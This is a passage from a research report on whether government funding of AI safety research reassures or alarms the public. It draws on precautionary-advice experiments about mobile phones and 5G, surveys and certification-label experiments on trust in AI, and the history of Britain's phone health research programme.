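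The third experiment tested whether precautionary advice leads people to report physical symptoms. Some people develop symptoms merely because they believe an electromagnetic field is present, which researchers call a nocebo response. In *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?*, Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues (2018) put 137 people in front of a fake Wi-Fi device. Those who had read precautionary advice beforehand reported no more symptoms than those who had not.

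Böhmert concluded that the rise in concern is too small to have further effects. That seems right for anxiety and symptoms, but perhaps not for behaviour. He describes a study by Cousin and Siegrist in which 54% of people who read a booklet with precautionary advice were inclined to change how they used their phones within two weeks, compared with 35% of those whose booklet omitted the advice. However, people can follow sensible advice without feeling more frightened.

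### Advice that people can follow themselves

The two most recent experiments concern 5G mobile networks, and their results are the least alarming. Participants read information from a fictional national radiation protection agency, with or without tips on reducing their own exposure, such as keeping calls short.

Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2025), in *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?*, tested 727 people in Germany and 721 in Greece. They expected the tips to raise concern and lower trust. Only one measure of concern rose, the perceived danger "if you do not take any precautions", and only in Germany. In both countries, people who had read the tips trusted radiation protection authorities slightly more. In Greece this difference was statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for how much the topic mattered to each person, but only narrowly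 (p = 0.047). Because they ran many tests, this is weak evidence that precautions build trust.

It also did not reappear in the team's larger experiment. *RF-EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* (Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2026) compared three texts among 2,169 people in the same two countries. Average trust was 4.44 out of 7 with basic information and 4.42 with the tips. The tips again raised the rating of the danger to someone who takes no precautions, from 3.90 to 4.26, and this time they did so in both countries. But they did not clearly raise worry, which went from 3.31 to 3.44.

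The third text in that experiment also explained what "precaution" means and how it differs from prevention, which deals with proven risks. The researchers hoped that this would reassure people, but worry rose to 3.61, clearly above the level in the group with basic information, and trust did not improve. This is evidence against the idea that the public would worry less if officials explained the precautionary principle properly.

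The effect seems to have shrunk since 2005 rather than disappeared. On general measures of worry or danger, people who read the advice were slightly more concerned than the others in the Australian study, in both countries in the 2025 study, and in the 2026 study, by about 0.07 to 0.11 standard deviations. Each gap could be due to chance, but four in the same direction look more like a very small rise in concern than no rise.

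Worry differed far more between countries. In the 2026 study it averaged 4.30 in Greece and 2.55 in Germany, a gap about 13 times as large as the one between readers with and without the tips.

By contrast, Freudenstein, Wiedemann and Brown (2015), in *Exposure Perception as a Key Indicator of Risk Perception and Acceptance*, surveyed 2,454 people in six European countries and found that lower exposure made masts more acceptable in a fictional scenario. Accepting a mast is different from feeling safe near it, but the result suggests that people can respond well to a precaution when they can see what it achieves.

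### Why a precaution might alarm people

The simplest explanation of these results is that people read the precaution as a sign of danger, but there are at least two others. One is that the texts may have seemed inconsistent, because they told people that the existing limits were safe and then recommended doing more. A reader can resolve this inconsistency by deciding that the limits are not so safe after all. Several of these researchers have suggested that the cause is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two conflicting beliefs.

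The later evidence does not support this explanation. Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues asked people in 2026 how consistent the information was, and those who had read the tips found it more consistent than those who had not. The Australians who read a reason for the advice were not clearly less concerned than those who read only the advice, although the researchers did not check whether the reason made the text seem more consistent.

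The other explanation is that reading more about a risk makes it seem bigger, whatever the text contains. In the 2026 experiment, people who read the longest text worried the most. But length can hardly explain the first Innsbruck result, where a single sentence made the difference.

### A small model of the two inferences

The simple model below illustrates when the safeguard effect should outweigh the danger signal. It is this report's own, and nobody has fitted it to data.

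Suppose a person thinks AI is dangerous with probability p. The person also thinks the government is L times as likely to fund safety research if AI is dangerous as if it is not. If L is 1, the government would be equally likely to fund the research either way, so the funding is no evidence of danger. The larger L is, the stronger the danger signal. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, a person who learns of the funding should now think AI dangerous with probability

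pL / (pL + 1 − p).

The person also believes that the research will remove some fraction r of the harm that a dangerous AI would do. Assume that they credited no protection before they heard the news, and count the full harm as 1. Their expected harm was then p before the news, and afterwards it is the new probability multiplied by (1 − r). It falls only if

r > (1 − p)(1 − 1/L).

Take someone who thinks AI is probably harmless, with p = 0.2 and L = 2.

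1. Imagine 100 possible worlds that fit what this person knows. AI is dangerous in 20 of them and harmless in 80.
2. Suppose the government would fund safety research in 60% of the dangerous worlds and 30% of the harmless ones, which makes L equal to 2. It then does so in 12 dangerous worlds and 24 harmless ones.
3. The person learns that the government has funded the research. Only those 36 worlds remain possible, and AI is dangerous in 12 of them. The probability of danger has risen from 20% to 33%.
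4. If the research achieves nothing, expected harm has risen by the same amount, from 0.20 to 0.33.
5. To bring it back to 0.20, the research must remove 40% of the harm, because 60% of 0.33 is 0.20.

If this person believes the research will remove half the harm, expected harm falls to about 0.17 and the news is reassuring on balance. If they believe it will remove a quarter, expected harm rises to 0.25 and the news is alarming.

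Now take someone who is already worried, with p = 0.7. The same news raises the probability of danger from 70% to 82%, and the research has to remove only 15% of the harm to compensate. Alarm has less room to grow in people who are already alarmed. The thresholds for other values are:

| Belief that AI is dangerous before the news | L = 1.5 | L = 2 | L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2 | 27% | 40% | 64% |
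| p = 0.5 | 17% | 25% | 40% |
| p = 0.7 | 10% | 15% | 24% |

Forty per cent is a lot to expect of a new research programme. So if the model is roughly right, news of safety funding is most likely to alarm people who had not thought of AI as dangerous, and most likely to reassure those who had. About half of Americans already say they are more concerned than excited about AI, which suggests that the news may alarm fewer people than it once would have. But people can be concerned about jobs or cheating in schools without giving p a high value.

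The phone experiments partly fit this picture. Participants rated the danger to someone who takes no precautions, which roughly measures how dangerous they think the fields are, and the danger to someone who does take precautions, which measures how much danger they think remains. In the 2026 experiment, the tips raised the first rating by 0.36 points and the second by only 0.09, an increase that could be chance. People seem to have concluded that the fields were more dangerous than they had thought, but that following the tips would remove most of the added danger. Böhmert's finding that precautions mainly affect people who are not anxious by nature also fits if such people start with a lower p, but later results on anxiety were inconsistent.

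The comparison between Germany and Greece supports the model less than it seems to. In the 2025 study, the tips clearly raised perceived danger only in Germany, as the model would predict, since the Greeks were more worried to begin with. But the rise was 0.35 points in Germany and 0.22 in Greece, and the samples were too small to show a reliable difference between the two.

The model covers concern but not trust, and it treats AI as either dangerous or harmless. It also assumes that the person did not already believe any protections were in place. Someone who had vaguely supposed that the government had AI under control might be dismayed to learn that it was still funding research into how to control it.

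### How far the results carry over to research funding

These experiments tested exposure advice, stricter limits and rules about where masts go, but not research funding, although the researchers knew that research was an option. Wiedemann and Schütz mention research-related measures in their introduction, and *A short guide to risk communication* (Wiedemann, 2005), a set of symposium slides, lists "more research" first among four strategies for coping with public fears.

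People might react more calmly to research than to a stricter limit. A government that cuts a limit to a tenth implies that the old limit may have let something harmful through, while one that funds a study may imply only that nobody knows yet. Peter Sandman, an American risk communication consultant, made a similar distinction in his December 2003 essay *Because People Are Concerned*. He argued that government precautions are more likely to alarm a worried public than to reassure it, but he called research an appropriate response to public concern, which is a weaker claim than calling it reassuring. His view is informed opinion, and he acknowledged that he had found little evidence on how precautions affect concern. He was also writing about people who were already worried, and the mobile phone company Vodafone commissioned the essay.

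Public reaction to AI safety funding may be worse than the reaction to the recent 5G texts. Those texts described precautions readers could take themselves, and readers became more confident that they could reduce their own exposure. Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues suggested in 2025 that this may be why their results were milder than those of the older experiments, in which governments or other bodies did the protecting. Most people can't carry out AI safety research themselves, so if the suggestion is right, the older and more alarming experiments are the better guide to the effect of a funding announcement. But nobody has compared the two kinds of precaution in a single experiment.

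The older experiments mostly tested students and mostly described measures that somebody else would take, while the large general-population studies in Australia, Germany and Greece all used advice about precautions people could take themselves. The effect may have shrunk because the precautions changed, because the participants did, or because people had grown used to mobile phones. Researchers cannot separate these explanations with the existing data.

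The texts about phones also included an official statement that current limits were safe. People may have been unsettled partly because this statement seemed to contradict the precautions. An announcement about AI safety research need not include such a statement, so it might not have that effect. But it may well mention disasters, which a leaflet about headsets would not.

Finally, these experiments measured reactions within minutes, among people who had little choice but to read the texts. Few people give a government announcement as much attention as the 5G studies required. The researchers kept each text on the screen for at least 30 seconds and excluded anyone who could not say afterwards what "EMF" stood for.

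## How evidence of safeguards can raise trust

AI safety research could raise trust in two ways. It could do so directly, when people hear of the research and feel better protected before any system has changed. Over time, it could also make products fail less often, which would raise trust even among people who never hear of the research.

### What people say would make them trust AI

Surveys regularly find that people say they would trust AI more if it came with safeguards. The largest, reported in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), was an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries. The University of Melbourne ran it between November 2024 and January 2025 with funding from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. Respondents read a list of measures, each completing the sentence "I would be more willing to trust an AI system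 if…", and on average 83% agreed.

The most popular measure was a right to opt out of having one's data used (86%). Accuracy monitoring, human override, staff training in safe use and laws to govern the system each scored 84%. Assurance by an independent third party came last, at 74%, although it is the item most like the work of a state safety institute. No item mentioned research. The figures are so close that many respondents may have approved of safeguards in general rather than compared them.

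For *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey run with the Alan Turing Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute asked 3,513 UK residents a similar question in October and November 2024: what, if anything, would make people more comfortable with the use of AI? The sample came from a panel that recruits its members at random, which makes it more reliable than a panel of volunteers. Respondents could choose several answers. They most often chose laws and regulation (72%, up from 62% two years earlier), followed by procedures for appealing against an AI's decision (65%) and information about how a system had reached its decision (61%).

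Helen Margetts of the Turing Institute said these results suggested the importance of the government's promise to fund regulators to build up their AI expertise, which she thought should foster public trust. She was quoted in the survey's press release, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). Hers is a reasonable guess about regulators, but it does not necessarily apply to funding a research institute that has no power to make or enforce rules.

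Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a 2025 Gallup survey of US adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works on technology and national competitiveness. In the survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% put speed first. Asked who should test AI systems before release, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves. These are policy preferences, and Gallup did not ask whether any of the tests would change how much people trust AI.

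### Why stated comfort is a weak forecast

People who say that laws would make them more comfortable are guessing how they would feel in a situation they have not been in. Even a sincere guess can be a poor guide, partly because the answer doesn't include how much more comfortable they would be. The 72% of British respondents who gave this answer could include both people who would go from very uncomfortable to fairly uncomfortable and people who would stop worrying altogether.

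People also learn about the safeguard from the survey question itself. Outside a survey they would have to notice it on their own, and mostly they don't. Gillespie and colleagues found that 83% of people knew of no law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. In the Czech Republic, where the European Union's AI Act applies, only 5% knew of any.

As with support for a safety institute, the wish for safeguards may come from distrust. In the Gallup survey, 30% of those who favoured keeping the rules trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 56% of those who would rather develop AI as quickly as possible. Supporters of safety rules are largely people who do not trust AI at present, and we can infer little from their number about how many of them a government could persuade to trust it.

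The best evidence comes from the 17 countries that the Melbourne team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024. The share of people who said they would be more likely to trust AI if assurance measures were in place rose from 72% to 80%. Meanwhile, willingness to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%, and the share who were worried about them rose from 49% to 62%. In the British surveys, the share who said that laws would make them comfortable also rose, as did concern about all six uses of AI that appeared in both waves.

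Respondents may still have been right that safeguards would reassure them, because governments may not have supplied the safeguards they had in mind. But when a growing number of people say this, it looks more like a sign that they are worried than that trust will rise.

### What predicts trust across 47 countries

Gillespie and colleagues also built a structural equation model, a statistical model that estimates how strongly each of several beliefs predicts trust once it has taken the others into account. It gives each belief a weight, and a larger weight means a closer link:

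| What people believe | Weight in predicting trust in AI |
|---|---|
| Current safeguards are adequate, and organisations will use AI in the public interest | 0.62 |
| AI will bring benefits | 0.23 |
| They understand AI and can use it (including any training) | 0.11 |
| AI carries serious risks | −0.08 |

Together these beliefs account for 79% of the variation in trust between respondents. The data come from a single moment, so the top row cannot show whether belief in safeguards builds trust or follows from it. People who already trust AI may assume that somebody has made it safe.

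The top row is also partly a measure of trust itself. One of the four statements about safeguards is that there are "enough safeguards to make me feel comfortable" with AI, and anybody who feels comfortable with AI is likely to agree, whatever they think of the law. The row also includes confidence in government, technology companies, banks, retailers, universities and hospitals, so the 0.62 can't be attributed to public policy alone.

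Respondents were also probably not judging actual safeguards. On average, 43% called the existing ones adequate, although only 17% could have named any law or policy. In Germany, which the EU's AI Act covers, 33% thought the safeguards adequate, the same share as in Britain, which had no comparable law. In the comparison of 17 countries, the German figure fell from 41% in 2022 to 31% in 2024, the period in which the EU adopted the Act. Most of the Act's duties had not yet begun to apply, so the decline does not show how well the Act works. But it suggests that passing a major law does not necessarily make people feel protected by one.

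Differences in how people answer surveys may also strengthen the measured link between seeing safeguards as adequate and trusting AI. In India, 73% called the safeguards adequate and 76% were willing to trust AI, while in Japan the figures were 23% and 28%. Part of that gap is surely real, but people in some countries agree more readily with survey statements of any kind. In a model that pools all 47 countries, some of that tendency will appear as a connection between safeguards and trust.

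As the bottom row shows, people's concern about risks hardly predicts whether they trust AI systems once the model accounts for their other beliefs. If the weight roughly reflects cause and effect, a rise in concern as small as the one in the phone experiments would barely change trust. The danger signal might then make people slightly more worried about AI without making them any less willing to use it. It could still lower trust if people who hear about dangers also conclude that the existing safeguards are inadequate.

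### Experiments that add a safeguard

Experiments like those on mobile phones avoid most of these problems. In AI, researchers have run such experiments mainly with certification labels, similar to the organic mark on food.

The most favorable result comes from a study with a weaker design. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, asked 302 Swiss adults to rate their trust in two imagined AI systems from 0 to 100. Average trust was 66.7 for a system making low-stakes choices, such as recommending music or planning a route, and 49.4 for one making high-stakes choices, such as a medical diagnosis or a loan decision. Participants then learned about the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss certificate with 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment. They rated both systems again, this time with the label, and trusted both more than before.

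However, the same people gave both ratings, and between the two the researchers asked them whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, so they could easily have guessed what the study was about. No comparison group rated the systems twice without seeing a label, so some of the increase may have come from the questions rather than the label.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals on AI systems generally had no effect on trust, although trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals for verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified, even though they understood these less well than any other kind. This bears directly on the surveys, because the safeguard participants wanted most did not generally make them more trusting.

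The most informative experiment is by Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*. A robo-advisor is a program that invests people's money for them. The researchers recruited 520 people in Germany and asked them to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could hand any part of it to an online bank's adviser. They divided the participants at random into four groups:

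- The first group met "FinBot", an AI adviser, and learned nothing about any checks on it.
- The second read that the TÜV, an organisation that Germans know for inspecting cars, had tested and certified FinBot.
- The third read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that FinBot worked correctly.
- The fourth met a certified human adviser.

On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust in FinBot was 3.16 without any assurance, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. The differences could easily be due to chance, and the kind of assurance accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in trust. The published averages and spreads imply, with 95% confidence, that neither the certificate nor the proof raised trust by more than about a tenth of a point.

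Inattention does not explain this. Participants who read about the proof felt they had a clearer idea of how FinBot worked than those who read nothing (3.30 against 2.95), so at least some of them had taken the information in. The result also fits poorly with a popular explanation of the mixed results on labels, which *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) summarises as a "trust tipping point". On this account, labels should help most when people find a system moderately trustworthy, and do little when they already trust it or have decided not to. Participants' trust in FinBot started near the middle of the scale, so a label should have helped.

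Tausch and colleagues ask in their title whether verification might be decisive for investment even if it leaves trust unchanged. Participants gave the verified FinBot more money on average than the FinBot without assurance (€56,020 compared with €51,673), and the median was also higher (€65,000 compared with €50,000). But the amounts varied so much within each group that these differences, too, could be due to chance. The researchers also raise the possibility that seals influence behaviour without people realising it, but their data neither support this nor rule it out.

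The wording may have weakened the safeguards' effect on trust. Participants were told that the certificate did not ensure that FinBot functioned correctly and that the proof did not ensure appropriate processes. They also had none of their own money at stake, which probably made the checks seem less important. Still, an honest account of a real safety programme would need similar disclaimers, and most people reading it would have even less at stake.

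The words used to describe AI seem to affect people's general impressions of it more than their judgements of specific situations. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. Those who read about "trustworthy" AI saw the technology as easier to use and more benevolent, but they judged three specific driving scenarios no differently. If news of safety research worked in the same way, it might improve the reputation of AI without making people more willing to rely on it.

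People can also be suspicious of safeguards. In an online experiment with 757 people, *Why So Skeptical?* found that scepticism about the trust seals on websites led consumers to mistrust the provider and feel less protected. The seals had nothing to do with AI, so this is evidence by analogy, but it suggests that people may see a badge of safety as a sales technique, particularly if the organisation displaying it has something to sell.

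### When people hear that there are no safeguards

An experiment about AI systems that can feel suggests why good news about safeguards has so little effect. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked respondents to imagine working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest AI model could feel things. Some respondents read that safeguards were in place, some read that there were none, and a control group read nothing about safeguards. All respondents answered on a five-point scale from opposition to support.

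Across the public and AI researchers together, support was about one point higher with safeguards than without, a very large difference for a survey experiment. Among the public, most of the difference came from lower support when people read that there were no safeguards: 21% were supportive, compared with 42% in the control group, who read nothing. Support was 48% among those who read that there were safeguards, but with about 250 people in each group, the gap between 48% and 42% could be chance.

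The experiment measured support rather than trust, and its scenario was very different from a chatbot or a loan decision. The pattern still makes sense, because most people probably assume that a powerful technology comes with some protection, much as they assume that somebody has inspected the lift they are in. They therefore learn little when told that the protection exists, but are shocked when told that it doesn't.

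If that is right, a promise of protection would mostly confirm what people already assumed, while news that scientists are still looking for ways to control AI could be more like the news that cut support by half.

### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to test whether people who are told that their government funds AI safety research trust an AI system more or less than people who are told nothing. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies of public attitudes to AI from 2011 to 2025, of which about 12% (roughly 31) used survey experiments. It sorts them by subject, from healthcare and policing to robots and generative AI, and has no category for research funding. A relevant experiment could be filed under a broader heading such as ethics and governance, but searches for this exact question have not found one.

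Until someone directly tests how funding safety research affects trust, studies of labels are the nearest substitute, and they probably overstate the effect. A label applies to the product a person is about to use, whereas a research programme covers no particular product and its results may apply to systems that do not exist yet. If a TÜV certificate cannot raise trust in the adviser that carries it, a university grant is unlikely to raise that trust either.

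People may, however, see a label as company marketing but a public programme as a sign that the authorities have AI risks under control. News of research could also raise trust in the government or a safety institute without changing trust in AI products, which is mostly what the label experiments measured. A small direct effect therefore remains possible, but no experiment supports the claim that safety funding raises trust in the AI people use.

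### Trust that follows experience

The second half of the robo-advisor study produced a much larger effect. After participants invested, the researchers told them that five imaginary years had passed. A randomly chosen half read that their adviser, either FinBot or a human, had earned 10% a year, and the other half read that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after the gain than after the loss. At that difference, a random participant from the gain group would be more trusting than one from the loss group about 81% of the time.

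Failure seems to have affected trust more than success did. The published figures imply that the gain raised trust by about 0.35 points on the five-point scale and the loss lowered it by about 0.65, even though the loss involved less money. At that ratio, a product needs roughly two good outcomes to make up for a bad one, and preventing failures should do more for trust than adding impressive new abilities.

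Tausch and colleagues also expected an assured FinBot to lose more trust after a failure than an unassured one, because the assurance had raised people's hopes. They found no clear sign of this, which suggests that publicising safety work does not make a later failure more damaging to trust. A failure that embarrasses a government in the newspapers might affect trust differently.

These findings support the slow form of the safeguard effect, but they also show that trust can depend on luck. Participants changed their opinion of the adviser based on the result, even though the researchers had told them that market conditions contributed to it. A product can therefore earn trust for years without deserving it if nothing goes visibly wrong, and a carefully made product can lose trust through no fault of its makers.

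Survey results are consistent with the idea that good experience builds trust, but they cannot establish it. In the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025), an Ipsos poll of 3,727 UK adults in May and June, 26% of weekly users saw AI as a risk to society, compared with 56% of non-users. Regular use was still linked to a favourable view after the analysts adjusted for demographic differences. But the most common barrier to using AI, named by 38% of respondents, was a lack of trust in what it produces. Distrust therefore also keeps people from becoming users, and the institute describes a spiral in which trust and use reinforce each other.

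In the 17 countries surveyed twice, the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% in 2022 to 67% in 2024, while their average trust in it fell from 4.5 to 4.3. Across the full 2024 sample, 56% of employees who used AI said it had led them to make mistakes in their work. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people had discovered the tools' limits and adjusted their trust to match. If so, experience with a product can lower trust as well as raise it, because people also learn when the product makes things up.

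Safety research could plausibly raise trust by reducing the errors people notice, but this applies mainly to research into everyday failures. Suppose someone asks an assistant 20 questions a week and notices that one answer in 20 is wrong. They see about 52 errors a year. If research halves the error rate, they see about 26 and may well notice the difference.

Suppose other research halves the yearly chance of a major AI disaster, from 2% to 1%. This could be worth far more than better answers. But 98 years out of 100 would have had no disaster anyway, so users would notice no change in those years. Research on keeping advanced AI under control is mostly like this. It makes a collapse in trust less likely, though an opinion poll taken in a year without a disaster wouldn't show this benefit.

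### What aviation has that a research budget lacks

The aviation argument that MPs heard in 2016 relies on enforceable certification, accident investigation and a long record of safe flights. Research money alone provides none of these, and it is unclear from the argument which of them keeps passengers calm.

The robo-advisor experiment tested certification and track record separately. Some participants were shown that FinBot had a certificate from a trusted inspector, and others that it had a good record of profits. The record had by far the larger effect. If that carries over to flying, passengers are calm mainly because planes arrive safely, and the regulator matters because it helps keep flights safe. But profits are not the same as safety, and FinBot's certificate had no legal force, whereas German drivers know the TÜV from a legally required car inspection. Nobody has tested whether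 a legal power to withdraw an AI product would reassure people more than a voluntary seal.

In the British survey, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators, and not only private companies, have the power to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm. When the Ada Lovelace Institute published the figure in March 2025, it noted that British law did not require anyone to test the large models on which other AI products depend. Regulators also lacked powers to restrict the sale of AI products outside narrow fields such as medical devices. In the institute's *Great (public) expectations*, Parker (2025) argued that AI must be "safe before sale" if the public is to have confidence in it. Parker's argument is for binding rules, which a larger research budget would not provide.

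Such a system needs research. A regulator cannot enforce a rule that AI must stay under human control unless somebody has worked out how to measure whether it does. Aviation authorities similarly rely on decades of research on metal fatigue, which few passengers have thought about. That research makes it possible to inspect aircraft and ground the unsafe ones, and the public sees that planes do not crash. A government that funds only the research is funding a part of the system that the public does not see.

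Funding safety research could be worse for trust than doing nothing if nobody can make companies act on the findings. When an aviation authority finds a dangerous fault, it can ground the aircraft, so people learn of the danger and the protection together. A research institute that finds a dangerous fault in an AI model can publish it and ask the company to act. If the model stays on sale, people who read the report learn that the product is unsafe and that nobody has stopped its sale.

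## What publicly funded safety research did to opinion about phones, crops and nanotechnology

Governments have paid for safety research on disputed technologies before. Britain co-funded research into whether mobile phones harm health and paid for field trials of genetically modified (GM) crops. The United States funded research into the hazards of nanotechnology, which makes materials and devices at a scale of billionths of a metre. None of these programmes dealt with AI, so this is evidence by analogy. But they ran for years, so they can show how people respond to findings as well as to announcements, which experiments with a single text and a questionnaire cannot.

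### Mobile phones: what Britain paid for

*Managing the Possible Health Risks of Mobile Telecommunications* (Timotijevic and Barnett, 2006) traces the British programme to April 1999, when Tessa Jowell, the minister for public health, ordered a review of the research on phones. She told Parliament that there was no consistent evidence of a risk, but that the public was worried and "It would be wrong to ignore that concern." Some of the worry therefore came before the precautions.

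The review group's report, IEGMP (2000), became known as the Stewart report after the group's chairman, Sir William Stewart, a former government chief scientific adviser. The bioengineer Kenneth Foster quotes its main conclusions, that on the balance of evidence radio waves below the existing limits did not harm the general population, but that nobody could yet call them totally free of risk. The group therefore recommended, as precautions, that Britain adopt exposure limits five times stricter than the country's own guidelines, that phone companies stop marketing to children, and that children avoid non-essential calls. It also asked for a public leaflet and a large research programme under an independent panel. According to Foster, headlines around the world reported the precautions but not the scientific findings.

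Ministers accepted the precautionary approach and welcomed the report's "measures to reduce public concern". They expected precaution to calm people, which makes Britain a useful test. But they published the leaflet and announced the research in the same month, December 2000 (Hansard, 2001), so any later change in opinion could be a response to either.

The research became the Mobile Telecommunications and Health Research (MTHR) programme. It began with £7.36 million, half from the government and half from industry, and had received about £13.6 million by the time it closed in 2012, or a little over £1 million a year. To keep the funders from influencing the results, an independent committee chose and supervised the projects. Stewart chaired it until November 2002, and its members included a representative of the World Health Organization. The committee funded only 16 of the first 82 proposals.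 In the programme's experiments on volunteers, neither the volunteer nor the researcher knew whether the phone was transmitting.

The committee summed up the first six years in MTHR's *Mobile Telecommunications and Health Research Programme Report 2007* (2007). None of the published studies had shown that radio waves from phones harm health. People who had used a phone for less than ten years had no more cancers of the brain and nervous system than other people, and researchers found no convincing evidence that phone signals cause the symptoms some people blame on them. The clearest danger was that talking on a phone impairs driving, even with a hands-free set.

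But cancers can take 10 to 15 years to appear, few people had owned a phone for that long, and hardly anyone had studied children. The committee asked for more research, and the funders committed about another £6 million. MTHR's *Mobile Telecommunications and Health Research Programme Report 2012* (2013) describes the later results. One team compared almost 1,400 young children with cancer to four times as many without it, and found no link to phone masts near the mother's home during pregnancy. Another compared about 800 people with leukaemia to 600 without it, and found no link to phone use. By the end, the programme had paid for 31 projects and almost 60 papers in scientific journals.

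This was good news, but anyone who hoped the research announced in December 2000 would reassure people had to wait until September 2007 for the first overall report, which left the question of long-term use unresolved. A later Department of Health leaflet told readers that researchers had found no link with cancer in the first ten years of use, but that the situation for longer use was less clear. The official advice was still that children should make only essential calls.

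### How few people knew, and what they made of it

One MTHR project, reported in *Public responses to precautionary information from the department of health (UK)* (Barnett, Timotijevic and colleagues, 2007), surveyed a representative sample of 1,742 people about their response to the government's advice. Only 15% had seen the leaflet on phones and 10% the leaflet on masts, and 53% did not recognise any of the advice when asked about it. The survey does not appear to have covered awareness of the research programme, but a programme run by a scientific committee was probably less familiar than a leaflet intended for everyone who bought a phone.

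Those who knew of the advice tended to say that it had made them more concerned rather than reassured them, particularly if they disliked uncertainty and had a poor knowledge of what the leaflet contained. A single survey cannot show whether the leaflet frightened its readers, because people who were already worried had more reason to pick it up.

In late 2005, Barnett, Timotijevic and colleagues asked 173 volunteers to read about the government's approach and then consider three pieces of advice from the leaflet: keep calls short, limit children's calls, and check how much energy a handset transmits into the body. *Precautionary Advice about Mobile Phones* reports that for each piece of advice, 50% to 60% said it slightly or greatly increased their concern.

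Yet those answers were not measurably related to any others in the questionnaire. People who said the advice had increased their concern were not noticeably more worried about phones than the others, did not trust the government less, and were no more inclined to change how they used their phones. They may have been describing how a sensible person ought to react to such advice. With 173 people, the study could have missed a weak connection, but if the advice had seriously frightened half of them, their answers about worry should have shown some sign of it.

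The same study found that people valued precaution in principle but were less willing to see it as a sign of good governance. The more uncertain they thought the government was about the risks, the less they saw precaution as good governance (a correlation of −0.33). Officials would hope for the opposite, since they justify precaution by pointing to uncertainty.

Timotijevic and Barnett's eight focus groups, in London and Brighton, help to explain why. Only two participants, both from a group that was protesting against masts, knew that the government had a precautionary policy. When the researchers told the others about it, the most common response was disbelief. Participants pointed out that companies were still putting up masts, and that the government had earned a fortune by selling them licences for the new 3G networks. One man remembered the sum as £18 billion. The auction had raised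 about £22.5 billion, more than 1,600 times the research programme's eventual total spending.

Few people became worried on hearing the details. Some approved, some were indifferent, and one pregnant woman said she would have forgotten about it by the time she left the room. The clearest sign of alarm came from a group of protesters, one of whom said, "It makes me think that we're right, then, with our concerns." Another added that they probably would not be sitting there if there were nothing to worry about. She took the study's existence as evidence of a risk. Her single remark, made when she was already campaigning, is the closest this research comes to addressing whether funding safety research alarms people.

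### Burgess's argument that precaution fed the fear

The sociologist Adam Burgess has made the best-known case against the British policy. He believes the phone scare had no scientific basis, and argues that official precaution gave shape to vague anxieties because people reason that there is "no smoke without fire". He thinks this effect was strongest among campaigners, and that the government's caution encouraged protests and alarming news coverage. spiked's *The wrong signals* (2005) gives his view that the Stewart report combined an exemplary review of the science with a self-conscious response to public anxiety.

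Some of Burgess's better evidence comes from news coverage. In January 2005 the National Radiological Protection Board, by then chaired by Stewart, repeated the call for precaution. Burgess (2005), in *Dial-a-scare*, notes that its report contained little new, yet the *Sun* put it on the front page under the headline "Mobiles 'a danger to children'". The *Sunday Times* ran "Get Off that Mobile, Expert Tells Children", according to Microwave News' *U.K.'s NRPB Calls for Precaution* (2005). By contrast, Burgess, in *Cellular Phones, Public Fears, and a Culture of Precaution*, found that no British news outlet covered an official Dutch report that found no evidence of a hazard and no need to limit children's calls.

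If newspapers generally behave like this, they will report a research programme's warnings immediately but may never report its studies that find no harm. A funder cannot solve this problem by choosing good scientists. The January 2005 headlines also appeared more than two years before the programme's first overall report, so readers saw a new warning before most of the reassuring results had been published.

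Burgess is less convincing about the public at large. Precautionary advice cannot have alarmed the many people who never came across it, although headlines about it might have. Jowell also cited public concern as her reason for ordering the review, so precaution did not create the worry, even if it later sustained it. Stilgoe (2007), in *The co-production of public uncertainty*, also objects that explanations like Burgess's treat the controversy as a kind of moral panic and neglect the science. He sees no clear line between what scientists were unsure about and what the public feared. The MTHR committee's list of unanswered questions gives this some support, since it included long-term use and children's health, which also made headlines.

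### What happened to opinion about phones

No British survey seems to have included the same question about phones both before and after the Stewart report. The figures people usually quote come from Eurobarometer and appear to show a steep rise in concern while the research was under way. The newspaper article *Two in three believe radiation from phones damaged their health* (2007) reported that 65% of Britons in the 2006 survey thought phones affected their health and 71% thought masts did. It said the figures across Europe had gone "sharply up" since the previous survey.

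Eurobarometer's *Electromagnetic Fields* (2007) contains the numbers behind that claim. They cover the 15 countries that were EU members in 2002:

| Thought to affect health | 2002 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones | 55% | 73% |
| Phone masts | 58% | 76% |
| High-tension power lines | 64% | 75% |
| Computers | 47% | 64% |
| Household electrical equipment | 34% | 57% |
| Housing conditions | 73% | 74% |
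| Noise | 81% | 81% |
| Chemicals | 93% | 91% |

Eurobarometer changed the question between the two surveys. In 2002 people said whether each item affected health or not. In 2006 they could answer "to a big extent", "to some extent" or "not at all", and the table adds the first two together. Someone with a faint suspicion about their phone might have said no in 2002 and "to some extent" in 2006.

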